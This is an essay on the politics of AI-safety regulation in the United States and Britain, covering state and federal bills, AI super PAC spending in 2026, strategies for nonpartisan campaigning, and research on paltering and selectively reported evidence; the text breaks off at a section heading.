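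A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans but does not make them build a way to shut their models down. The same party and governor were in charge both times, so the lighter burden on companies and the weaker opposition from industry probably explain the different outcome. An expert report that Newsom commissioned in the meantime may also have influenced him.

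In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, despite industry lobbying for the ban. The House had already passed the bill with the ban in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted against it. In the Senate, the Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew because she thought it did too little to protect children and musicians. After their deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban. The vote count therefore exaggerates how united senators were. The ban failed because Republicans were split over states' rights and the safety of children.

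Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement are not statutes. Trump's determination to beat China and the industry's wish for a single set of rules explain the order better than party division does, since he had to act alone after enough Republicans refused to help him.

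### States going their own way

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a trade group that represents large technology companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group asked Connecticut's Democratic governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In Colorado, however, legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may not have been decisive, since Colorado's governor had had doubts about the original law since he signed it.

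The clearest example of White House influence comes from Republican-controlled Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass the senate. Republican voters still backed Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

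California and New York, which have the best-known laws on advanced models, are both run by Democrats. But in Utah, many Republican legislators apparently didn't oppose AI safety rules until the White House told them to. State AI laws could still divide by party, as gun laws did. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won full control of six more states that month and will have 30 governors.

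Differences between states have some benefits. At a debate in December 2026, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said a three-year federal freeze on their laws would be "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group that opposed Connecticut's law, replied that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small companies. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That division is sensible, but it depends on Congress acting on those risks.

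Washington's main response to the alarming incidents of 2026 was a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce it in court. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that several company heads were calling for regulation, so industry resistance can't fully explain why there was no law. Trump still put the race with China first, and the leaders of his party in Congress did not force a decision on legislation. The accord is even less secure than an executive order, since a company can abandon it without waiting for the next president.

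### How long does a one-party law last?

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, shows what can happen when a party acts alone. Every Republican in Congress voted against it. The Senate had 50 Democrats, so they used reconciliation, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. Because reconciliation covers only taxes and spending, the Democrats relied mainly on tax credits for clean energy and electric cars instead of limits on emissions.

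Democrats hoped that the clean-energy tax credits would win friends in Republican districts, which received much of the new investment. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. That summer, nearly all of them voted for the budget bill that cut the credits back. The Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws from the same bill. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit at the end of September 2025. To qualify, new wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived.

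A large part of the law therefore lasted only about three years, though that is still longer than Biden's AI order lasted. Research on other programmes suggests that partisan change was part of the reason. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that federal programmes created since 1971 were more likely to be ended when the party balance in Congress had shifted since they were created.

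The Affordable Care Act is an exception. It also passed without Republican votes, yet an attempt to repeal much of it failed in the Senate in 2017, when three Republicans voted with the Democrats. By then millions of people had health insurance because of it. Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts if enough people come to depend on it. It may be hard to build that kind of support for AI safety rules, because people can't identify the accidents that audits prevented.

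AI rules would be harder to repeal than the climate credits. Because the credits were tax measures, Republicans could cut them through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation can't normally be used to repeal a duty to audit models or report incidents, so opponents of such a duty would need 60 senators to remove it. They could still weaken it by electing a president who declined to enforce it. And if Democrats abolished the filibuster to pass AI rules without Republican votes, a later Republican majority could repeal them with a simple majority too.

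### Federal AI bills since the election

Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A month after the election, he signed a bill that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they use or to generate their own. He thanked its Democratic sponsors by name and said "bipartisan" might be the most important word in describing it (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

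The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that the House passed the bill by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour. Trump got the faster construction he wanted, and Democrats could say they had protected household bills. The law does nothing about dangerous AI models, but it shows that Trump will sign a bill with Democratic support if the bill also gives him something he wants.

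The leading bill on AI risk started with a similar bargain. In July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would make developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, states could not add their own obligations on those subjects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

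Two weeks after the election, Trahan published a new outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. She also wanted audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Her version is stronger as written, but companies would still face different rules in different states, so it offers much less to Republicans who want a single national standard.

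Other bills have sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require developers to be able to shut their systems down. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Republican senator. Moran also helps to lead a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. By contrast, the main sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence are Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders says he still thinks Trump might be persuaded on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day".

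In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto because it should push Democrats towards lighter rules. Democrats might instead pass a strict bill, let Trump veto it and campaign on the veto in 2028. Lee argued in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) that parties do this more often when either could win the next election, because they then gain more from a clear contrast with the other side than from a compromise.

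Trahan could probably pass her version in the House with Democratic votes alone. She would then need at least four Republican senators to support what had become a Democratic bill.

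## Ways of campaigning without joining a party's side

Any federal law on AI risk will need votes from both parties, so campaigners have to be credible to both Democrats and Republicans. Some try to do this by keeping quiet about every other political subject. Others make separate appeals to left and right, give money to candidates of both parties, avoid publicity, or win over legislators one at a time. None of these methods has produced a federal law yet, so campaigners have to judge them by smaller successes and by failures.

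### Speaking about AI risk and nothing else

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder how serious the asteroid can be. The essay accepts that a movement asking for treaties and for limits on the world's richest companies can't avoid politics. It asks campaigners to leave out only what it calls "hobby politics", such as their opinions on immigration or the Middle East.

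Under the essay's rules, organisations would take no position on subjects other than AI and endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI. People in more public roles would keep their other causes more private. Campaigners would also look for champions on the left and the right, because a universal message won't attract them by itself. The main argument for staying quiet on other subjects is that campaigners share a reputation, so one person's posts about immigration can make people less sympathetic to colleagues who never mention it.

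One reader replied that Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, posts about many subjects without making anyone doubt his concern about climate change. Another answered that Stallman's manner had still damaged his own causes. Nobody seems to have measured how much support campaigners lose through such posts, but they give up little by trying to stay off other subjects.

But staying silent on other issues doesn't stop people from assigning a movement to a side. Much of the early money for AI safety research came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculating costs and benefits. A former Biden official quoted in Transformer said Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Events can also link a movement to a party, whatever campaigners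 say. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, summed up the 2026 elections as "the techlash is blue", the Democrats' colour.

A stricter rule is to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Campaigners who followed it would not have asked President Biden for his 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. But the rule lets either party stop a campaign by refusing to sponsor anything.

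### Separate appeals and populist allies

People who would never attend a protest about extinction may attend one about their children or their electricity bills. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, says extinction is his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First calls job losses, surveillance and data centres symptoms of a small group of billionaires gathering power without restraint. He thinks people who worry about loss of control have been describing the same problem from another angle.

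A broad alliance has already won one important fight, defeating the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes its members as people who in 2016 might have been on the floor of the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of Breitbart, a right-wing news site. They could each oppose the ban for their own reasons.

Leicht argues that the same alliance is badly suited to passing a law. In 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have written the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and funded the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan that, according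 to Leicht, ignored its safety measures. He thinks child-safety groups, trade unions and populists would never give up state laws for narrow rules on advanced AI, so their allies can't either.

Leicht admits he liked the draft, and he doubts it would have passed anyway. The groups that opposed it were betting that they would get a better offer as the public became more worried. After the election, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, which gives that bet some support, though Obernolte has not agreed to the proposal.

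Allies may also reject the belief that makes AI risk urgent. A reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* observed that many people on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work. They may help block a data centre, but they have no reason to fear superintelligence. On the right, a nationalist might support stopping AI development at home but oppose a treaty with China.

The 2026 campaign gives mixed evidence on whether campaigners stop talking about extinction. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation, attributes the pro-regulation camp's success to turning the fear of extinction into a campaign about jobs, child safety and data centres. Democrats broadcast 659 advertisements that mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. Democrats also won four Republican districts on which the safety campaign concentrated, so an approach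 meant to appeal to both parties mostly helped one. But NDTV Profit reported that Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, still mentioned extinction in his victory speech, where he attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction.

Campaigners can also make separate appeals to different political groups without joining a coalition. Leicht wants politicians of every kind to be able to explain AI safety to their own voters, with one stressing national security and another the power of large companies. Such appeals are honest if the campaigner believes each of them and would be content for every audience to hear them all.

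### Funding candidates of both parties

The election funds are the most expensive attempt to stay out of party politics. The nonprofit Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, one bipartisan, one backing Democrats and one backing Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the nonprofit had raised $80 million by June 2026, against a target of $50 million. A month later it promised $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. Anthropic, its largest known donor, stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, although the gift could free up other money for them.

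Shortly after the midterms, when two races were still undecided, NDTV Profit gave these results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal rules |
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The spending figures are less certain than they look. Public First supplied its own total, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races across all groups. The larger totals may include state races and spending outside the super PACs.

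Neither network spent much on the races that decided which party would control Congress. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated from official filings that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores.

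#### The New York primary

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in the Manhattan primary of June 2026. Public First and other groups that favour AI regulation spent about $19 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

Neither side got the result it paid for. Public First failed to elect Bores, and Leading the Future, which opposed him, saw him lose to another supporter of regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Lasher, promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told the two companies in his victory speech, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". The two groups' spending may not have decided the race, since observers already expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to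 support him.

Both networks may have been spending mainly to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushes AI regulation without consulting the industry will become a target. Public First wanted to show that such a person would have help. Before the vote, Michigan Public quoted Molly White making a similar point, that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. If the networks were trying to send a message, the outcome of the primary made it confusing. Bores lost, but the attacks made him nationally known, and OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew his second donation.

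#### Why win rates say little about influence

A fund can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, which may explain why Leading the Future's record looks much better than Public First's. If a fund supported 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and eight in races that could go either way, it should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money had no effect, compared with the 41 that Leading the Future got.

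The network did poorly when it backed candidates who were in real danger of losing. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's Republican arm also spent over $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. 2026 was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, so these defeats don't prove that the money was useless. Although Public First also funded both parties, its Democrats did better than its Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

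Spending also tends to be highest where a candidate is in trouble, which makes money look less effective than it is. In *Election results*, White examined primary spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91 per cent), but only 72 per cent of their dollars were spent on the winning side. A few expensive defeats like Bores's can produce such a gap.

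A winning candidate may also ignore a donor's wishes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect. Donalds then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Public First had also run advertisements for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" after he won.

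Money can have influence that election results don't show. For example, a table of wins and losses doesn't show whether a candidate said nothing about AI because they feared an $8 million attack. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare how legislators vote on AI bills with how they would have voted if neither fund existed. They can't observe the second, but once Congress has voted on enough bills, they could compare the votes of members from similar districts who did and didn't receive support.

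#### Leicht's warning about visible money

Leicht expects much more of this spending, because employees of AI companies will become rich when their companies go public, and many of them want to improve AI policy. He fears that the money will go through a handful of well-known organisations. When one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to attack, if only to deny its rival a victory to boast about. The attacker doesn't need to spend as much. In Manhattan, $8 million was enough to turn $19 million of support into a national story about technology companies buying an election.

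Leicht also argues that such fights frighten politicians away from AI altogether. The autumn campaign is partial evidence against this, since many Democrats constantly attacked the AI industry. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than industry money. But most of those Democrats talked about data centres. Politicians may still avoid the issue of losing control of AI, as Leicht fears, because few voters would defend them over it.

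Leicht proposes creating many separate organisations, each able to talk to a different political camp and some of them at odds with one another. He reasons that if every camp received some of the money, none would gain by campaigning against it. Defenders of the present approach think a single well-funded group is more likely to win important fights. Leicht replies that once a group has persuaded some politicians to care, spending millions more achieves little, as Bores's defeat suggests. Having more organisations would not hide that most of the donors work for a few AI companies, though, and a reporter who traced the money could make the whole network look like an attempt to conceal its donors. Leicht concedes that the arrangement may seem undemocratic, but argues that the money is coming anyway.

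### Working out of public view

For years, people who worried about AI risk avoided these problems by talking privately to officials and company executives. Private talks give party leaders less reason to take opposite sides and let specialists discuss technical rules without turning them into slogans.

Quiet campaigners can arouse suspicion when someone notices them. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and try to keep some research secret. Ngo does not accuse them of selfishness, but he argues that a selfish group would do the same things, so outsiders can't tell the difference and have good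 reason to be suspicious.

He lists several reactions that have already happened, including criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial press coverage, and a movement in favour of faster AI development and freely available models. The history of the leading AI companies makes suspicion easier because, as Ngo notes, people concerned about AI safety helped to found three of them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this in Transformer to finding that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

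Ngo recommends that campaigners do more to inform the public and to prevent anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also wants them to stop thinking it is their job to ensure a good outcome, because people who think this way try to control everyone who might spoil their plan. Their attempts cause a backlash, which makes them more anxious to take control.

A later reader's review gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The reviewer thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue nonpartisan, but did not dispute the post's facts. The reviewer argued that, without deep changes to the electoral system, more attention to AI safety will bring more polarisation, so campaigners must give up some attention to avoid polarisation. That is too strong as a general rule, because senators from both parties united against the highly publicised ban on state AI laws. But the reviewer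 is right that being open is not enough to stop the parties from dividing over an issue.

By the end of 2026, AI was too prominent for anyone to keep the whole subject out of public view, but campaigners can still negotiate the details of a bill in private. People would have less reason to suspect them if they published their funders, their proposals and a list of the officials they meet. Publishing these would do campaigners little harm unless they were asking for something they could not defend in public.

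### Recruiting legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefs British legislators privately on extinction risk and asks each one to sign a public statement. The statement mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The briefings began in late 2024, and by May 2025 staff had met more than 70 legislators from several parties. By December 2025, more than 100 had signed, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

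This method should make it harder for either party to claim the issue as its own. A Conservative who hears about the statement can see that other Conservatives have signed it, and does not have to rely on a Labour politician's word. Unlike the campaigns over data centres, this method also has supporters sign a text that mentions extinction.

Getting a parliamentarian's signature is much easier than getting a law passed. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules on the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. British governments control most of Parliament's timetable, so a hundred sympathetic members can't force a vote. Many of the signatories are unelected members of the House of Lords, so nobody can threaten them with an expensive election campaign.

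American campaigners could copy the briefings, starting with Nathaniel Moran's House caucus on AI safety. But support from individual politicians can give way, as it did for Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah after the White House objected. Winning over individuals works best before party leaders take a position. Once a leader opposes a bill, each recruit needs a reason to defy that leader, such as local voters who want it.

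### Does taking sides cost credibility?

Scientists who join a campaign often worry that the public will stop trusting their research. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 American adults a post by an invented climate scientist. In one version he only reported a finding. In others he described the dangers of climate change, set out the advantages and drawbacks of possible remedies, or urged people to act. In the last two he supported a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones.

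People found the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one about nuclear power, where his credibility fell. Their trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the versions. An AI researcher could therefore probably call for audits without losing the public's trust, though an unpopular demand might do more harm. Only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also measured the reaction to a single post, whereas a well-known campaigner makes the same demand for years.

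Endorsing a politician seems more dangerous. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). He showed a random half the endorsement and the other half an announcement about the journal's new visual design.

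Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who saw the announcement. They were also more than a third less likely to request the journal's COVID-19 articles when Zhang offered them, and they trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but most of the changes among them were too small to distinguish from chance. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

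Neither experiment was about AI or tested a group that endorses candidates from both parties. Such a group might lose less trust than *Nature* did, or it might annoy both sides. The results still suggest that researchers can support a policy more safely than a candidate. An institute such as METR, whose reports Democrats and Republicans might both accept, would risk losing their trust by endorsing anyone. Public First has less trust to lose because people already know it exists to help candidates win.

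## How true statements can add up to a false picture

Suppose an AI model has failed two of its ten safety tests, and a journalist asks the company's spokesman whether it has failed any. He answers, "It passed eight very demanding tests." The answer is true, but the journalist will probably conclude that the model failed none.

A misleading truth is a literally accurate statement that leaves its audience with a false belief. Using one deliberately is called paltering. If the spokesman had said "No", he would have been lying, unless a colleague had given him the wrong results, in which case he would have made an honest error. If the journalist had said "So it passed everything" and he had kept quiet, he would have misled her by omission. He could also have called the company's safety record "second to none" without knowing or caring whether it was. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this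 kind of talk "bullshit" in a 1986 essay. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, which a liar has to keep track of in order to hide.

Every public statement leaves something out, so omission alone can't make a statement misleading. A simplification is fair if the missing details would not change what the audience concludes about the question at hand. "It failed two of its ten tests" leaves out how the tests worked and who ran them. This simplification is probably fair for a newspaper reader who wants to know whether anything went wrong, but it may not be for a regulator deciding whether the failures matter.

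Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains why listeners who hear about eight passes infer that there were no failures. Grice argued that people in a conversation expect one another to say as much as the occasion requires, to have grounds for what they say, to be relevant and to be clear. They use these expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Grice called this implied meaning implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the teacher would have praised the student's philosophy if there had been anything to praise.

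The spokesman relies on the same expectations. He was asked about failures and mentioned only eight passes, which would be a full answer only if there had been no failures. Grice also noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. The spokesman could have added "and it failed two others", so he can later insist that he never claimed a perfect record.

### How palterers and their targets see it

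In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested how well misleading people with true statements works in negotiations. In one experiment, 80 students played the owners of land worth much more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. Each student asked a buyer, secretly working for the researchers, whether he planned commercial development. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, and others said truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property.

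| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, once sellers knew the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, deceived almost as many sellers as lying did, and the small differences could be due to chance. Sellers who learned the truth also thought the palterer was about as dishonest as the liar.

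People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, judge themselves more kindly than the people they mislead do. In an online experiment with 98 pairs of buyers and sellers, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had misled rated it 2.8. These buyers could partly blame their instructions, but a fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly also paltered, so some people may not see paltering as dishonest. In a survey of 184 executives, 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said they told outright lies that often.

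Other researchers have accused one of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, three of her four co-authors say the survey of executives was the only data she helped collect for this paper, and the fourth does not know. The experimental data are therefore more reliable than the survey data.

Unlike these negotiators, campaigners may lose no trust until a journalist or an opponent exposes them, because most of their audience will never learn what they left out. They also cannot rely on feeling that they were honest, because the palterers felt the same. They would learn more by asking a few people outside the campaign what they understood from its message.

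### Twelve alarming results

Statements can also add up to a false picture when none of them is misleading on its own. Suppose researchers run 100 tests of AI systems, and 12 show an alarming behaviour. Hypothesis A predicts the behaviour in 20 per cent of tests and hypothesis B predicts it in 10 per cent, so each alarming result is twice as likely if A is true. Someone who starts with even odds, hears only the 12 alarming results and treats them as all the evidence will double the odds on A for each one, and end up favouring A by 4,096 to 1.

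The 88 quiet results count the other way. Each has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.9 under B, so it favours B slightly. One such result hardly matters, but 88 of them outweigh the alarms:

2<sup>12</sup> × (0.8/0.9)<sup>88</sup> ≈ 0.13

The full evidence favours B by nearly 8 to 1, so a listener who began undecided and heard all of it should think A about 11 per cent likely. The listener who heard only the alarms is more than 99.9 per cent sure of A, even though every report they heard was true.

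To correct for this, a listener has to know how the speaker chose what to report. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, points out that hearing someone say "the fourth coin flip came up heads" is different from seeing the fourth flip. The listener has observed a speaker who decided to mention that flip, and the remark could mean almost anything, depending on why. The same 12 alarming results can support either hypothesis:

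| How the speaker chose the 12 results | What they support |
|---|---|
| Picked 12 tests before seeing any results, and all 12 were alarming | A, by 4,096 to 1 |
| Ran 100 tests and published 12 alarming results, whether or not there were more | A, by about 3.3 to 1 |
| Ran 100 tests and published every alarming result | B, by nearly 8 to 1 |

The number of tests matters as much as the rule. If the speaker published every alarm, 12 alarms favour A if there were at most 82 tests and B if there were more. A listener who doesn't know the total can't tell which hypothesis the reports support.

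Yudkowsky also warns against using this point to dismiss every unwelcome argument as selective. A true statement from a hired advocate is still evidence, especially for someone who already knows the other side's best arguments. The people most likely to be misled are those who hear only one side of an unfamiliar subject, as many voters new to AI risk do. Courts deal with the problem by hearing two advocates, each with a reason to mention what the other leaves out. Campaigners and AI companies could do the same for the public if one publicised the 12 alarms and the other the 88 quiet tests. But neither side gains much from publicising an ambiguous result, and few people listen to both sides equally.

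### A propagandist who never lies

In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed research favouring the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether such a strategy could work without any false findings.

We can picture their model as a choice between two medical treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. In each round, scientists who favour the new treatment try it on some patients, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to reject it searches all the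 scientists' results and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly.

Some studies give misleading results by chance, and a propagandist can use them. If each scientist tries a new treatment on ten patients, about 26 per cent of the studies will record fewer than five successes, even though the new treatment is better. With 20 scientists, that makes about five misleading results in every round. The share of misleading results falls to about 13 per cent with 100 patients per study, and to less than 0.1 per cent with 1,000.

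Across a wide range of settings, Weatherall and colleagues found that the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. They describe the process as a tug of war, in which each round multiplies a policymaker's belief in the new treatment, B, by two factors:

B<sub>t+1</sub> = Y<sub>P</sub> × Y<sub>S</sub> × B<sub>t</sub>

The scientists' average effect on policymakers is always above 1, and the propagandist's is always below 1. When the product of the two is less than 1, every further round of research leaves policymakers more mistaken.

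Policymakers did better when they listened to more of the scientists and when studies were larger. Adding scientists to the field often made policymakers do worse if each still heard from the same number, because the propagandist then had more results to choose from that were misleading by chance. A propagandist who paid for new research did best by splitting it into tiny studies and publishing only the ones with misleading results. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one result for each side could slow policymakers' progress towards the truth, although in that version of the model they still moved towards it.

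The policymakers in this model are less rational than they seem. They treat the studies the propagandist selects as ordinary evidence and never ask how he chose them, which is the mistake Yudkowsky describes. They also count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar. They suggest that policymakers might also learn to allow for selection, but did not model this. Their results therefore apply to trusting listeners, who may well be the majority.

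A campaigner or an AI company could select studies in the same way without paying for any research. Their audience's beliefs would then shift in the direction they chose, whether or not it was the right one.

### Why silence doesn't always give the withholder away

Economists have an argument that speakers who disclose facts selectively should fail to mislead people. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. Suppose five AI companies have scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, and the public knows that each company has a score. If all of them stay silent, people will assume an average score of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish theirs. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the company with 3 publishes as well. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes too. People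 can then work out that the silent company scored 1.

Similar reasoning can make a weak argument count against the person who offers it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses a statistical model to show that a listener who knows a speaker is selecting evidence may rationally move away from the speaker's conclusion. If a campaigner picks an unimpressive example of a dangerous AI, such a listener can infer that the campaigner has nothing better.

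Milgrom noted that his result requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back, as if he could verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". People often can't do this with AI companies. A company that publishes no results on deception may have had bad ones, or it may never have run the tests. Listeners also have limited time. In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer still isn't fooled, because he assumes the rest are no better than the weakest fact he heard, but he learns less than he would from full disclosure.

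The argument fails more completely when listeners don't know there is anything to withhold. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* that disclosure may then be incomplete. A reader who has never heard that AI models can recognise safety tests won't notice that a company's report doesn't mention whether its model did. Likewise, a viewer who doesn't know that researchers repeat a scenario many times won't ask a campaigner how many runs went well.

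The experimental evidence for this is thin. In *Disclosure under Unawareness* (2017), Li and Schipper had people play 15 rounds as buyers and sellers of a product whose quality only the seller knew. In the sixteenth round the product gained a second feature, and in one version of the experiment only the sellers learned about it. Full disclosure was rarer in that version, but the difference was only marginally significant. In later work they again found results that fitted the theory, but traced them to buyers who became confused when sellers mentioned the new feature.

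### From the paper to the hearing

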